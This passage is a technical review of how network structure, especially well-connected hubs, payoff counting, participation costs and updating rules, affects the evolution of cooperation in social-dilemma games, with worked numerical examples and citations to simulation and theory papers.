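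A link between hubs can also spread defection. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) argues that when one hub turns to defection, the hubs linked to it are likely to follow, so cooperation may not last even when many hubs cooperate. In the example above, the risk is 0.8 per cent per round, but it lasts as long as the defecting hub earns more.

Triangles around hubs can also help or hinder cooperation, depending on b. According to *Topological conditions of scale-free networks for cooperation to evolve* (2011), they help cooperation become established among players with few contacts when b is low. When b is high, they let defectors invade players of all degrees more evenly, and small groups of cooperators are less likely to survive.

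### Being exploited hurts more than temptation

In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts extended the comparison to other games. They fixed R = 1 and P = 0 and varied the temptation T from 0 to 2 and the sucker's payoff S from −1 to 1. These ranges cover the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game (T > 1 > S > 0) and the stag hunt (1 > T > 0 > S). In the stag hunt, cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator, but a player who cooperates alone gets the lowest payoff.

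| Network | Snowdrift game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | Cooperators and defectors coexist | Cooperators win only if S > T − 1 | Cooperators die out |
| Random, with moderate differences in degree | Defectors prevail only at higher T | Cooperators can resist at somewhat lower S | Cooperators survive in part of the range |
| Scale-free, links shuffled | Cooperators dominate at every T | Some cooperators survive at lower S | Cooperators and defectors coexist over a wider range |
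| Scale-free, preferential attachment | Defectors die out | Cooperators eliminate defectors where the two coexisted on the shuffled network | Cooperators withstand a more negative S |

Each simulation began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors in random positions and ran for 10,000 generations before measurement began. The pattern held for populations of 100 to 100,000 players, when players revised their strategies one at a time, and under other copying rules in which players never copy a worse-off neighbour.

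On scale-free networks, a high temptation (T) did little harm to cooperators, but a negative sucker's payoff (S) remained a serious threat. A cooperating hub with 20 contacts, half of whom defect, earns 10 + 10S. If S = 0, the hub earns 10, while a neighbour who exploits only the hub earns 2 when T = 2, so the neighbour is likely to copy the hub. If S = −1, the hub earns nothing, and no exploiter will copy it, however low the temptation. A high temptation raises the income of defecting hubs, but they lose that income as their neighbours copy them, whereas a negative S reduces a cooperating hub's income at the start, when it most needs its neighbours to copy it.

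Santos and colleagues add that random long-range links stop cooperators from forming compact clusters, so more of them end up next to defectors. This matters most when being exploited carries a penalty. On networks grown by preferential attachment, the links among the best-connected players restore some of the clustering.

### A single cluster of cooperators

In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues followed individual players to see who sustains cooperation. They compared networks grown by preferential attachment with random graphs, in which every pair of players is equally likely to be linked. Each network had 4,000 players with four contacts on average. After at least 5,000 generations, they tracked every player for another 10,000 and sorted them into those who always cooperated, those who always defected and those who kept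 switching between the two.

Over a wide range of temptations to defect, the players who kept switching strategies were the largest group. Random graphs had more permanent cooperators at low temptations, but their number dropped abruptly as the temptation rose. On scale-free networks the number declined gradually, and from moderate temptations onwards it was higher than on random graphs.

The permanent cooperators on scale-free networks always formed a single cluster that included the hubs. On random graphs they usually split into several clusters, so more of them bordered on players who sometimes defected. Players never copy anyone who earns less than they do, so a cooperator is safe from a defecting neighbour with a lower payoff. A cooperator with k cooperating contacts earns k, and a defector with n cooperating contacts earns bn, so the cooperator is safe if n is below k/b. At b = 1.5,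 a hub with 20 cooperating contacts is safe from any defector with 13 or fewer.

In Poncela and colleagues' simulations, shuffling the links of scale-free networks sometimes split this cluster of permanent cooperators into several, and there were fewer permanent cooperators than on either of the other networks. When b was between 1.2 and 1.9, players who kept changing strategy dominated the population and supplied most of the cooperation. The overall level of cooperation was still higher than on random graphs, and the best-connected players were still the most likely to cooperate.

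Poncela and colleagues also tried to predict cooperation from the number of contacts alone, by assuming that a cooperating neighbour is equally likely at every link. A cooperator with k contacts then earns a payoff proportional to k, and a defector with k contacts earns one proportional to bk. At b = 1.5, a defector with 20 contacts copies only cooperators with more than 30, while a cooperator with 20 contacts copies any defector with more than 13. On a shuffled network, about 9 per cent of neighbours have more than 30 contacts and about 20 per cent have more than 13, so cooperators meet players worth copying more often than defectors do.

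Under this assumption, cooperation persisted when all players above a certain degree started as cooperators. The method did not reproduce the cooperation seen in simulations with random starting positions. It leaves out the feedback between hubs and their neighbours, because it gives cooperating and defecting hubs the same share of cooperating neighbours.

The degree distribution is also a poor guide to cooperation on real networks. Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008), in *Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks*, simulated the game on two networks built from data on actual relationships and found very different levels of cooperation. The internal structure of the networks' communities and the links between those communities explained the difference, while the networks' overall statistics did not readily do so.

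### Hubs held by defectors

In the models above, the network is complete before play begins. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2008), in *Complex Cooperative Networks from Evolutionary Preferential Attachment*, let the network grow during play. Each newcomer makes two links and is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector. It chooses player i with probability

$$\Pi_i = \frac{1-\epsilon+\epsilon f_i}{\sum_j (1-\epsilon+\epsilon f_j)}$$

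where f_i is the player's payoff from the last round and ε sets how much payoffs matter. At ε = 0.99, a player who has earned 10 is nearly a thousand times as likely to receive a link as one who has earned nothing. Ten newcomers arrive between rounds of play.

At high ε the networks became scale-free and cooperation was highest, but the cooperators mostly had intermediate degrees and the largest hubs defected. This differs from fixed networks because new nodes keep joining. Half of them start as cooperators, and each gives a defecting hub a payoff of b but a cooperating hub only 1. The newcomers soon copy the defecting hub and stop adding to its payoff, but new cooperators replace them. Higher payoffs attract more links, so defecting hubs grow faster.

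When growth stopped and play continued, cooperation rose at temptations up to about 2.5 as cooperators took over well-connected positions. At higher temptations, the few remaining cooperators could not take over the hubs and died out.

In Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), *Cooperative scale-free networks despite the presence of defector hubs*, some hubs were still defecting ten million time steps after growth ended on networks grown with a temptation to defect of b = 2.2. This almost never happened when b was low but quickly became more common as b rose.

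These defectors survived because they had no direct link to a cooperating hub and shared many poorly connected neighbours with one. The shared neighbours alternate between copying the defecting hub and copying the cooperating hub. Each time they return to cooperation, the defecting hub receives b from each of them, so its total payoff never collapses. Their own payoffs are too low to convert either hub. *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks* (2009) describes the same kind of protection on networks that do not grow during play, and finds that isolating hubs from one another reduces cooperation.

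Networks that grew during play supported more cooperation than those grown by ordinary preferential attachment. Poncela and colleagues tested this by fixing a network grown at b = 2.1. Reassigning strategies at random left cooperation high, but shuffling the links reduced it to below the level on ordinary preferential-attachment networks, so the arrangement of links was responsible. Cooperating hubs in these networks linked to one another and to many players with few contacts, while defecting hubs linked mainly to players with few contacts. Links among cooperating hubs may matter more than links among hubs in general.

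When networks grow, cooperation remains vulnerable to high temptations to defect and to the strategies of the first players. In *Population Fluctuation Promotes Cooperation in Networks*, Miller and Knowles (2015) repeatedly cut the population back and let it grow again. Cooperation then flourished under a wider range of temptations and founding strategies, and could even emerge among non-cooperating players on random networks.

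### A local dilemma becomes a coordination problem

The results so far are mostly averages over many simulations. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, examined how the number of cooperators changes within a simulation. Their measure is the gradient of selection, the probability that the number of cooperators rises by one minus the probability that it falls by one. In a large well-mixed population of N players with j cooperators, the Fermi rule gives

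$$G(j)=\frac{j}{N}\,\frac{N-j}{N}\,\tanh\!\left[\frac{\beta}{2}(f_C-f_D)\right]$$

where f_C and f_D are the two strategies' payoffs and β is the inverse of the noise K. Defectors always earn more in the prisoner's dilemma, so G is negative for every mixture. On a network, a player's payoff depends on its neighbours, and no simple formula applies. Pinheiro and colleagues calculated each player's chance of switching at every moment and averaged the result over 20 million simulations for each type of network.

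They used 1,000 players with an average of four contacts and set T = B and S = 1 − B, which gives the cost-and-benefit game with r = B − 1. On regular random networks, the gradient was positive when cooperators were fairly rare and negative when they were common, so the population settled into a mixture of both strategies, as a well-mixed population does in a snowdrift game.

On networks grown by preferential attachment, the gradient was negative below a threshold share of cooperators and positive above it. The population therefore tended towards full cooperation or full defection, as in a stag hunt, even though each player still faced a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold exists because cooperators have to occupy the hubs before they can spread, and a few scattered cooperators seldom do. The threshold rises with B.

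The threshold also changes during a simulation. Cooperators start in random positions, and their number falls at first. As players copy their neighbours, cooperators become surrounded by other cooperators, and the share they need to spread falls. Pinheiro and colleagues show two runs at B = 1.25, where the benefit is five times the cost, each starting with half the players cooperating. In one run, the threshold fell below the share of cooperators and everyone eventually cooperated, while in the other it stayed above that share and cooperators died out.

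An average of 50 per cent cooperation on such a network can therefore mean that half of the populations cooperate fully and the other half not at all. *Topological conditions of scale-free networks for cooperation to evolve* also found only full cooperation or full defection on a family of scale-free networks with a low degree exponent.

*Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks* (2014) reports a case where the usual ranking of networks reverses. When players took past payoffs into account, cooperation rose sharply on preferential-attachment networks at b = 1.5. At b = 1.6 and 1.7, however, so many runs on these networks ended in full defection that average cooperation was lower than on small-world networks and random graphs, where neither strategy took over completely. The hubs were also no longer especially likely to cooperate.

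### How unequal should degrees be?

If unequal degrees help cooperators but make the outcome depend on a few hubs, an intermediate level of inequality may be best. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, tested this with networks in which each newcomer links to two existing players, choosing them with probability proportional to their age raised to the power α. At α = 0 newcomers choose uniformly, and larger values favour the oldest players more. In very large networks, the exponent of the degree distribution is

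$$\gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha}$$

so α = 0.5 gives 3, the exponent of the standard preferential-attachment network. Payoffs again followed T = λ and S = 1 − λ, where λ measures how harsh the dilemma is, and players copied one another by the Fermi rule. Pinheiro and Hartmann ran 10,000 simulations at each setting, with 1,000 players of whom half cooperated at the start.

Cooperation required a minimum level of inequality, especially when payoffs had little effect on copying. At β = 0.3, cooperators almost always won over the widest range of λ when α was between 0.6 and 0.9. These values correspond to exponents between 2.7 and 2.1, so the networks that most favored cooperation were more unequal than those grown by standard preferential attachment.

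When α rose past the optimum, cooperators could still win in harsher dilemmas but won less reliably in mild ones, and the average level of cooperation kept rising. The optimum is therefore the best value of α for guaranteeing cooperation, while a more unequal network gives a higher average. Pinheiro and Hartmann found this optimum at low selection pressure. They conclude that neither very equal nor very unequal societies offer the best outcome, but this claim is much broader than their result, because inequality in the model means only differences in the number of contacts on a fixed network.

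They attribute the loss of reliability to the small number of hubs. In the range where either strategy could win, the final outcome correlated strongly with the initial strategies of the best-connected players and only weakly with those of players with low or medium degree. Suppose, as a simplified example, that cooperation prevails whenever at least 30 per cent of the hubs start as cooperators. If each hub is equally likely to start as a cooperator or a defector, that happens 95 per cent of the time with ten hubs but only half the time with one.

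Pinheiro and Hartmann found that cooperation needs both cooperating hubs and a minimum share of cooperators in the rest of the population, and that harsher dilemmas require more inequality. *Influence of initial distributions on robust cooperation in evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma* varied where cooperators and defectors started. When defectors started on the hubs, the cooperators were players with few links, who are seldom linked to one another, and they survived in small, isolated groups. When cooperators started in the well-connected positions, they dominated at every level of temptation and every initial share of defectors tested.

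In group games, too, selection favours cooperation most easily when the number of contacts is moderately unequal. For 101,000 scale-free networks of 100 players each, *Public goods games on any population structure* calculated how much a common pot must grow for selection to favour cooperation. As the number of contacts became more unequal, the required growth first fell and then rose.

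## How the counting of payoffs decides whether hubs help

Hubs keep their lead over their neighbours only while extra contacts raise a player's score. This depends on how much is deducted from the score for each contact, and on whether modellers add up a player's payoffs or average them over its contacts.

### Adding a constant to every payoff

In a well-mixed population, adding the same amount to all four payoffs of the game changes nothing, because everyone gains equally and the usual copying rules depend only on payoff differences. The same holds on a regular network. For example, if two players with four contacts each earn totals of 3 and 1, and taking part in a game now reduces each participant's payoff by h = 0.6, both players lose 2.4. Their totals become 0.6 and −1.4, which still differ by 2.

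On an uneven network, players with more contacts lose more. A hub with 20 contacts drops from a payoff of 10 to −2, while a player with two contacts drops from 1 to −0.2. Under proportional imitation with b = 1.5, the player copied the hub in 30 per cent of comparisons before the drop, and the hub never copied the player. After the drop, the hub copies the player in 6 per cent of comparisons, and the player never copies the hub. Nobody has changed strategy, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma with the same differences between its payoffs.

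Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, give the general form. If a constant a is added to every payoff, the difference between players y and x, with k_y and k_x contacts, becomes

$$P_y-P_x+a\,(k_y-k_x)$$

The last term vanishes only when the two have equally many contacts. A cost makes a negative, which favours the player with fewer contacts.

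If both players earn an average of p per game before a cost of h per game, a player with k games has a total of k(p − h). The better-connected player is therefore ahead only when p exceeds h. In the example, p is 0.5 and h is 0.6, so the better-connected player is behind.

Adding a large bonus to every payoff can also do harm. In *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci simulated 10,000 players on scale-free networks and shifted all the payoffs by a constant. Subtracting 1 reduced cooperation. Adding 5 made the outcome unpredictable, with high cooperation in some runs and widespread defection in others. This is probably because a defecting hub still earns more than its neighbours after they copy it, so hubs spread whatever strategy they start with. With the bonus of 5, a hub with 20 defecting contacts earns 100, while a neighbour with two contacts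 can earn at most 13 at b = 1.5.

Luthi and colleagues propose avoiding this problem by measuring payoffs relative to the minimum that a player can guarantee itself, which in the prisoner's dilemma is the payoff for mutual defection. Adding a constant to all payoffs then has no effect, and their simulations still produced a good deal of cooperation on uneven networks. But this convention sets the payoff for mutual defection to zero. If maintaining a contact lowers a player's payoff, two defectors are worse off playing each other than having no contact, and the convention hides that loss.

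### When contacts have a price

In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda (2007) measured how large the participation cost, h, can be before hubs stop helping cooperation. He compared scale-free Barabási–Albert networks with random regular networks, each with 5,000 players and an average of eight contacts. Half the players cooperated at the start, and all players updated their strategies simultaneously by proportional imitation for 5,000 generations. The cost had no effect on the regular networks. On the scale-free networks, Masuda distinguished three ranges of h.

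| Cost per game (h) | Players whose strategies spread | Cooperation on scale-free networks |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.24 | Hubs | Higher than on regular networks |
| About 0.24 to 2 | Players with few contacts | Higher only at low temptations, then no longer higher |
| Above about 2 | Players with few contacts | Close to its starting level for a very long time |

The advantage shrinks quickly in the middle range. At h = 0.3, scale-free networks had more cooperators than regular ones only for temptations up to 1.4. At h = 0.6 the limit was 1.1, and at h = 1 the advantage was gone. Masuda also found that at low costs, players with few contacts changed strategy most often because they followed the hubs, while at higher costs the hubs changed most often.

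A cost of 0.24 is small compared with the average payoff when half the population cooperates, but not after cooperation falls, as it usually does at first on these networks. If cooperators and defectors met at random with b = 1.5, the average payoff per game would be 0.63 with half the population cooperating and 0.24 with about 17 per cent cooperating. A modest cost may therefore cause the reversal by removing the hubs' lead during the early fall, when the recovery depends on it.

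Above h = 2, scale-free networks appear to do better again, but Masuda shows that this is only because the simulations stop too early. Players with few contacts lose the least, so they can keep their initial strategies for more than 300,000 generations. After 5,000 generations, about half the population still cooperates whatever the temptation to defect, because half did at the start. Masuda expects cooperation to decline eventually.

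The pattern was the same in the cost-and-benefit game. In the snowdrift game, the cost also cancelled the advantage of scale-free networks, but cooperation fell by less.

Miękisz, Mohamadichamgavi and Łącki (2024) found in *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks* that cooperation can fall abruptly as the cost per link rises. In their model, one player at a time copies the most successful strategy in its neighbourhood, with one mistake per thousand revisions. On Barabási–Albert networks with an average of 12 contacts and b = 1.5, almost everyone cooperated at a cost of 0.40 per link. At 0.48 the population settled into a mixture of cooperators and defectors, and at 0.46 it kept switching between the two states. Random graphs, whose degrees vary much less, showed no such jump, and at high costs they had more cooperators than the scale-free networks.

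Their explanation starts with a single defector among cooperators. With the average number of contacts, k̄, it earns k̄(b − h). Its typical neighbour has more contacts than the average player, because a player with many links is more likely to be at the end of any given link. If that number is q, the neighbour earns q − 1 − qh. The two payoffs are equal when

$$h=\frac{q-1-\bar{k}\,b}{q-\bar{k}}$$

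Above this cost the defector earns more. For 10,000 players with an average of eight contacts, q is about 18, and the formula gives 0.52 at b = 1.5 and 0.21 at b = 1.9. Miękisz and colleagues report good agreement with their simulations, but the formula is only a rough guide. With an average of 12 contacts it gives 0.55, but they observed 0.46.

### Dividing payoffs by the number of contacts

Normalising payoffs removes the hubs' advantage more directly, since a player's score is then its average payoff per game. Wu, Xu and Wang tested this on Barabási–Albert networks in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, soon after Santos and Pacheco's paper. With proportional imitation, cooperators almost vanished at temptations above 1.4. When players copied their best neighbour, cooperation fell quickly and stayed low over a wide range. Under the Fermi rule, cooperators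 died out above a threshold. For each rule, the results broadly resembled those on random regular networks. With accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation, cooperation again dominated at every temptation.

In *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, Szolnoki, Perc and Danku moved gradually from one way of counting to the other. A player with accumulated payoff P_i and k_i contacts has the score

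$$\overline{P}_i=\alpha P_i+(1-\alpha)\frac{P_i}{k_i}$$

The score is the accumulated payoff at α = 1 and the normalised payoff at α = 0. Players had four contacts on average and revised their strategies one at a time by proportional imitation, with the denominator adjusted to keep probabilities below 1.

Cooperation fell steadily as α decreased. At α = 1 cooperators dominated at every temptation between 1 and 2, and at α = 0 they were practically extinct above 1.2. The hubs stayed influential at much lower values of α than those that sustained high cooperation. Strategies flowed from well-connected players to poorly connected ones for every positive α that Szolnoki and colleagues tried, and the flow reversed only at α = 0. The hubs were also the last players to give up cooperation.

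Hubs keep much of their advantage even when α is small. At α = 0.1, the hub with 20 contacts and a payoff of 10 scores 1.45, and the player with two contacts and a payoff of 1 scores 0.55. At b = 1.5, the second player then copies the hub in 21 per cent of comparisons, compared with 30 per cent at α = 1. At α = 0, both score 0.5 and neither copies the other. But hubs switch strategy far more often at small α, so cooperators cannot keep the hub positions.

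Luthi and colleagues point out that full normalisation makes hubs vulnerable to neighbours with very few contacts. Suppose a cooperating hub has 19 cooperating contacts and one defecting contact whose only link is to the hub. Under accumulated payoffs, the hub earns 19 and the defector earns 1.5. Under normalised payoffs, the hub earns 0.95 and the defector still earns 1.5, so the hub copies the defector in 37 per cent of comparisons. A cooperator can average at most 1, while a defector whose few contacts all cooperate averages b, which is 1.5 here.

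Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, asked whether the choice between accumulated and normalised payoffs matters as much when cooperators are rare. All 5,000 players began as defectors, and cooperators appeared only when players switched strategy at random. Accumulated payoffs gave far more cooperation than normalised ones, but the gap narrowed as the average number of contacts rose from 4 to 16. More contacts reduced cooperation under accumulated payoffs because a new cooperator faced more defectors. They increased cooperation under normalised payoffs, which Ichinose and Sayama attribute to rare clusters of cooperators being more likely to be linked to each other. In the cost-and-benefit game, cooperators survived under either method only when the benefit was large compared with the cost.

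Accumulated payoffs also make cooperation more fragile. Tomassini and colleagues let populations settle and then switched up to five players to the rarer strategy. When those players were cooperating hubs, defection sometimes spread in avalanches, and about one in six populations using proportional imitation failed to recover. Under normalised payoffs such disturbances had no noticeable effect, but cooperation was already much lower.

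### The game each player is really playing

Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, argue that normalisation changes the game itself. They use the star, a network in which one hub is linked to every other player, and these players, called leaves, have no other links. Let b now be the benefit of cooperation and c its cost, with b = 5, c = 1 and 20 leaves.

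With accumulated payoffs, every cooperator loses 1 to give its partner 5, and the hub plays more often than the leaves. Normalisation divides the hub's gains and losses by 20. A cooperating hub then loses 0.05 to give a leaf 5, while a cooperating leaf loses 1 to give the hub 0.25, so the leaf loses more than the hub gains. Most players on a scale-free network have few contacts, so normalisation makes cooperation less worthwhile for most of them. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that only accumulated payoffs allow a meaningful comparison between uneven networks, because everyone then plays the same game at different rates.

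Tomassini and colleagues see a case for both averaging payoffs and adding them up. A person with many contacts probably spends less time on each, and maintaining relationships takes effort, which averaging roughly captures. But some people do maintain many more relationships than others, which supports adding payoffs up. The disagreement is partly a factual one about how much time and effort each additional contact takes, and Masuda's h has the advantage of making that amount explicit.

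The effect of hubs also depends on how many games take place between strategy revisions. Maciejewski and colleagues simulated players who sometimes start a game with a random neighbour and sometimes reconsider their strategy, and whose payoffs return to zero whenever they copy someone. With few games between revisions, scale-free networks supported more cooperation than lattices. With many games, the two were almost indistinguishable, because differences between players emerged on the lattice by themselves. A player who happens to play more games tends to collect a higher payoff and is less likely to copy anyone, so it keeps its payoff and accumulates more.

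### The same count under different updating rules

Whether accumulated payoffs help also depends on how strategies spread. In death–birth updating, a random player dies first and its neighbours compete for the site. In birth–death updating, a successful player reproduces first, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Maciejewski and colleagues give the example of three equally successful players in a row. Under birth–death updating, the middle player is replaced in two thirds of all events. Under death–birth updating, the middle player replaces a neighbour in two thirds of them. Even when payoffs are equal, then, being well connected is a handicap under birth–death updating and an advantage under death–birth updating.

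Maciejewski and colleagues also calculated when weak selection favours cooperation on a very large star if players imitate by a form of the Fermi rule. With accumulated payoffs, the benefit must exceed three times the cost, while with normalised payoffs no benefit is large enough. The first result does not contradict Zhou and colleagues' proof that cooperators cannot prevail under pairwise imitation, because their model uses average payoffs per interaction.

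Under death–birth updating, cooperation fails on the star however payoffs are counted. When a leaf dies, the hub is its only neighbour and fills the site whatever its payoff. Payoffs matter only when the hub dies and the leaves compete to replace it. Every leaf has received the same amount from the hub, but the cooperating leaves have paid a cost, so defecting leaves always have the better chance. Each leaf has one contact, so dividing its payoff by the number of contacts makes no difference.

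| Updating on a large star | Accumulated payoffs | Normalised payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise imitation | Benefit must exceed 3 times the cost | Cooperation never favoured |
| Death–birth | Cooperation never favoured | Cooperation never favoured |

The timing of revisions can also matter. Tomassini and colleagues let all players copy their best neighbour at the same moment, with accumulated payoffs and a temptation of 1.8. In about a fifth of 40 runs, cooperation never recovered from its early fall. When players revised one at a time, cooperation was higher and varied much less between runs. If a defecting hub is surrounded by cooperators, simultaneous revision turns them all into defectors in a single step, whereas with one-at-a-time revision the first few converts reduce the hub's payoff, so the others are less likely to copy it. Under proportional imitation the timing made little difference,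 perhaps because neighbours already copy at different moments under that rule.

### When payoffs barely affect copying

Simulations can test only a limited number of networks and settings. Under weak selection, mathematicians can calculate the outcome. In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues published the best-known result, the rule for death–birth updating that Perc and Wang quote. If every player has k contacts, and k is much smaller than the population, a single cooperator has a better than neutral chance of taking over when

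$$\frac{b}{c}>k$$

The neutral chance, 1/N in a population of N players, is the chance that a single newcomer's strategy would take over if payoffs didn't matter. Cooperators do better with few contacts because each contact is then more likely to share their strategy.

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, replaced this rule with an exact condition for every network, including networks with links of different weights. Their main model averages each player's payoffs over its contacts. Because a cooperator competes for sites with its neighbours' neighbours, it does well if it earns more on average than a player two steps away.

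Let t_n be the average time that two players at opposite ends of a random walk of n steps spend with different strategies, if payoffs have no effect. Compared with a player two steps away, a cooperator loses c during the time t₂ in which the other player defects. It gains b during the additional time in which its own neighbours cooperate and the other player's neighbours do not, which is t₃ − t₁. Cooperation is favoured if the gain is larger, and the critical ratio is

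$$\left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^{*}=\frac{t_2}{t_3-t_1}$$

Each t_n can be found by solving a set of linear equations, because two players have the same strategy once their lines of descent, traced back through the network, have met. For a regular network of 100 players with four contacts each, t₁ is 99, t₂ is 98 and t₃ is 122. The critical ratio is therefore 98/(122 − 99), or about 4.3, close to the 4 given by the simple rule. If t₃ is smaller than t₁, the ratio is negative and selection can never favour cooperation, although it can favour spite. On a star, t₃ equals t₁, because any walk with an odd number of steps leads from the hub to a leaf or from a leaf to the hub.

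Allen and colleagues calculated the ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. It was positive for 71 per cent of them, and every positive value exceeded the average number of contacts. For many networks, the ratio is roughly the average number of contacts that a player's neighbours have. On a Barabási–Albert network of 10,000 players with an average of four contacts, that number is about 9 if links are arranged at random. Hubs therefore hinder cooperation under these assumptions, because cooperators on such a network would need roughly twice the benefit that they need on a regular network with the same average.

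The arrangement of links can still matter more than the number of contacts. Cooperation is impossible on a single star, but joining two large stars at their hubs lowers the critical ratio to 2.5. Joining many stars by linking every hub to every other lowers it to 1.5, which is less than the average of two contacts per player.

Strong ties between pairs help for a similar reason, because a player and its main partner often pick each other. In Iwata and Akiyama's ring of alternating strong and weak links, Allen and colleagues' formula for such networks gives a critical ratio of 2/(1 + d²), which falls from 2 with equal links to 1.6 at d = 0.5. How payoffs are counted hardly matters here, since every player has the same total link weight. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) shows that on all networks with this property, the effect of structure reduces to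 one number, an effective number of neighbours.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, used an approximation with accumulated payoffs and reached a milder conclusion. When cooperators pay a cost for each contact, the benefit-to-cost ratio has to exceed the average number of contacts, as on a regular network, but the more unequal the contacts, the less selection affects the outcome. Without selection, a newcomer's chance of taking over is proportional to its number of contacts. In a network with an average of four contacts, a newcomer at a hub with 200 has 50 times the average chance. The result therefore depends on where newcomers appear. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (2026) makes the same point about accumulated payoffs and concludes that modellers must specify both how payoffs are counted and how newcomers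 enter.

### Why weak and strong selection disagree

The simulations in which hubs help cooperation and the theory in which they hinder it differ in several assumptions. Santos and Pacheco accumulated payoffs, used proportional imitation and started with half the population cooperating. Allen and colleagues' main model averages payoffs, uses death–birth updating and starts with a single cooperator. On a star network, changing either the counting or the updating rule alone can reverse a result.

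Selection strength matters in its own right because the feedback between a hub and its neighbours requires payoffs to influence copying twice, once when neighbours copy the hub and again after they have changed its income. If δ is the strength of selection, each influence contributes a factor of δ, so the full loop is of order δ². Weak-selection theory keeps only terms proportional to δ and therefore omits this feedback. Neighbours in the theory still copy a hub at random, so a cooperating hub gathers some cooperators. But a hub with a high income attracts no more of them than a hub with a low one, and a defecting hub does not lose its followers when its income collapses.

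Accumulating payoffs also makes it hard to keep selection weak for every player. Let a player's reproductive rate be 1 + δ times its payoff, with δ = 0.01. A player with four cooperating contacts has a rate of 1.04, so its payoff hardly affects its reproduction. A hub with 200 cooperating contacts has a rate of 3. Li and colleagues therefore require the payoff of the best-connected player to be small, which for a large hub means an extremely small δ. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) notes that averaging payoffs can instead shrink the differences between players and so weaken selection even if δ stays the same.

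A supplementary calculation in *Public goods games on any population structure* shows that random copying proceeds in the same way whether payoffs are accumulated or averaged, and only the payoff comparison changes. Allen and colleagues also derived a critical ratio for accumulated payoffs. It weights each player's contribution by the square of its number of contacts, so a few hubs can dominate the result.

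Recent work does not settle the matter. In the 2025 study of weighted networks by Wang and colleagues, two million simulation runs per setting with a selection strength of 0.025 confirmed that more uneven networks need a higher benefit-to-cost ratio when links have equal weights. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, also from 2025, compares weak with strong selection and finds that unevenness has the opposite effect at both strengths. It also finds that the rate at which players change strategy at random matters more on uneven networks than on even ones.

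## Cooperators who divide a fixed contribution among their contacts

In the cost-and-benefit game, a cooperator bears a cost for every partner it helps, so hubs bear the highest cost of cooperating. Participation costs add to this, and Masuda found that they can cancel the hubs' advantage. In 2008 Francisco Santos, Marta Santos and Jorge Pacheco instead let each cooperator divide one fixed contribution among all its games. They use "social diversity" to mean differences in how many group games players join, how large those groups are and how much players give to each. These differences all follow from a player's position in the network, whereas Perc and Szolnoki's model assigns rank at random.

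### Group games on a network

In the public goods game, cooperators contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor F and then shared equally among all members. In a group of N players, a cooperator gets back F/N of each unit it contributes, so it loses by contributing if F is below N. The group gains whenever F is above 1. With five players and F = 3, a contribution of 1 returns only 0.6 to the contributor, but if all five contribute 1, each gains a net 2.

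On a network, every player is at the centre of one group, which consists of the player and its contacts. A player with k contacts therefore plays k + 1 games, one in its own group and one in the group around each contact. The 2008 study compared two rules for what a cooperator gives:

- With a cost per game, it pays c into each game, or (k + 1)c in total.
- With a cost per player, it pays c in total, or c/(k + 1) into each game.

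Under the first rule, a cooperator with 19 contacts contributes 20c in total and one with two contacts contributes 3c. Under the second, both contribute c in total, so the first puts c/20 into each game and the other c/3. Pinheiro (2011), in *The impact of diversity in the emergence of cooperation*, justifies the second rule with the example of time, since people who see more friends have less time for each. Pacheco (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action*, expects real situations to lie between the two rules.

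### Why a divided cost favours cooperating hubs

Suppose that c = 1 and F = 1.5, and that a hub has 19 contacts, ten of whom cooperate. Each of the 19 has one other contact, a defector whose other contacts all defect.

| | Cost per game | Cost per player |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's contribution to each game | 1 | 0.05 |
| A cooperating contact's contribution to each game | 1 | 0.33 |
| Hub's payoff if it cooperates | −4.7 | 1.4 |
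| Hub's payoff if it defects | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| A defecting contact's payoff if the hub cooperates | 1.3 | 0.3 |

With a cost per game, cooperation lowers the hub's payoff by 10.4. The hub then earns less than its defecting contacts, so none of them copies it and it may switch to defection. With a cost per player, cooperation lowers the hub's payoff by only 0.5. The hub still earns far more than its defecting contacts, so they tend to copy it, which raises its payoff.

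The hub gains because its cooperating contacts give more to each game than it does. Each cooperating contact adds F/9 to the hub's advantage over a defecting contact when cooperators divide a fixed contribution among their games, and F/3 when they contribute the full amount to every game. But in the second case the hub contributes 20 times as much in total. At F = 1.5, a hub that divides its contribution earns more than its defecting contacts once four of its 19 contacts cooperate, while a hub that contributes the full amount to every game never does.

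Dividing the cost gives no such help to a hub that cooperates alone. For this worst case, Pacheco derived the condition

$$F > \frac{s}{1-2/Z}$$

where Z is the size of the hub's own group and s is the size of the groups around its contacts. In the example, Z is 20 and s is 3, so F must exceed 3.3. The condition is the same under both rules, because when nobody else contributes, dividing the hub's contribution by 20 also divides every payoff by 20.

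### How far cooperation extends

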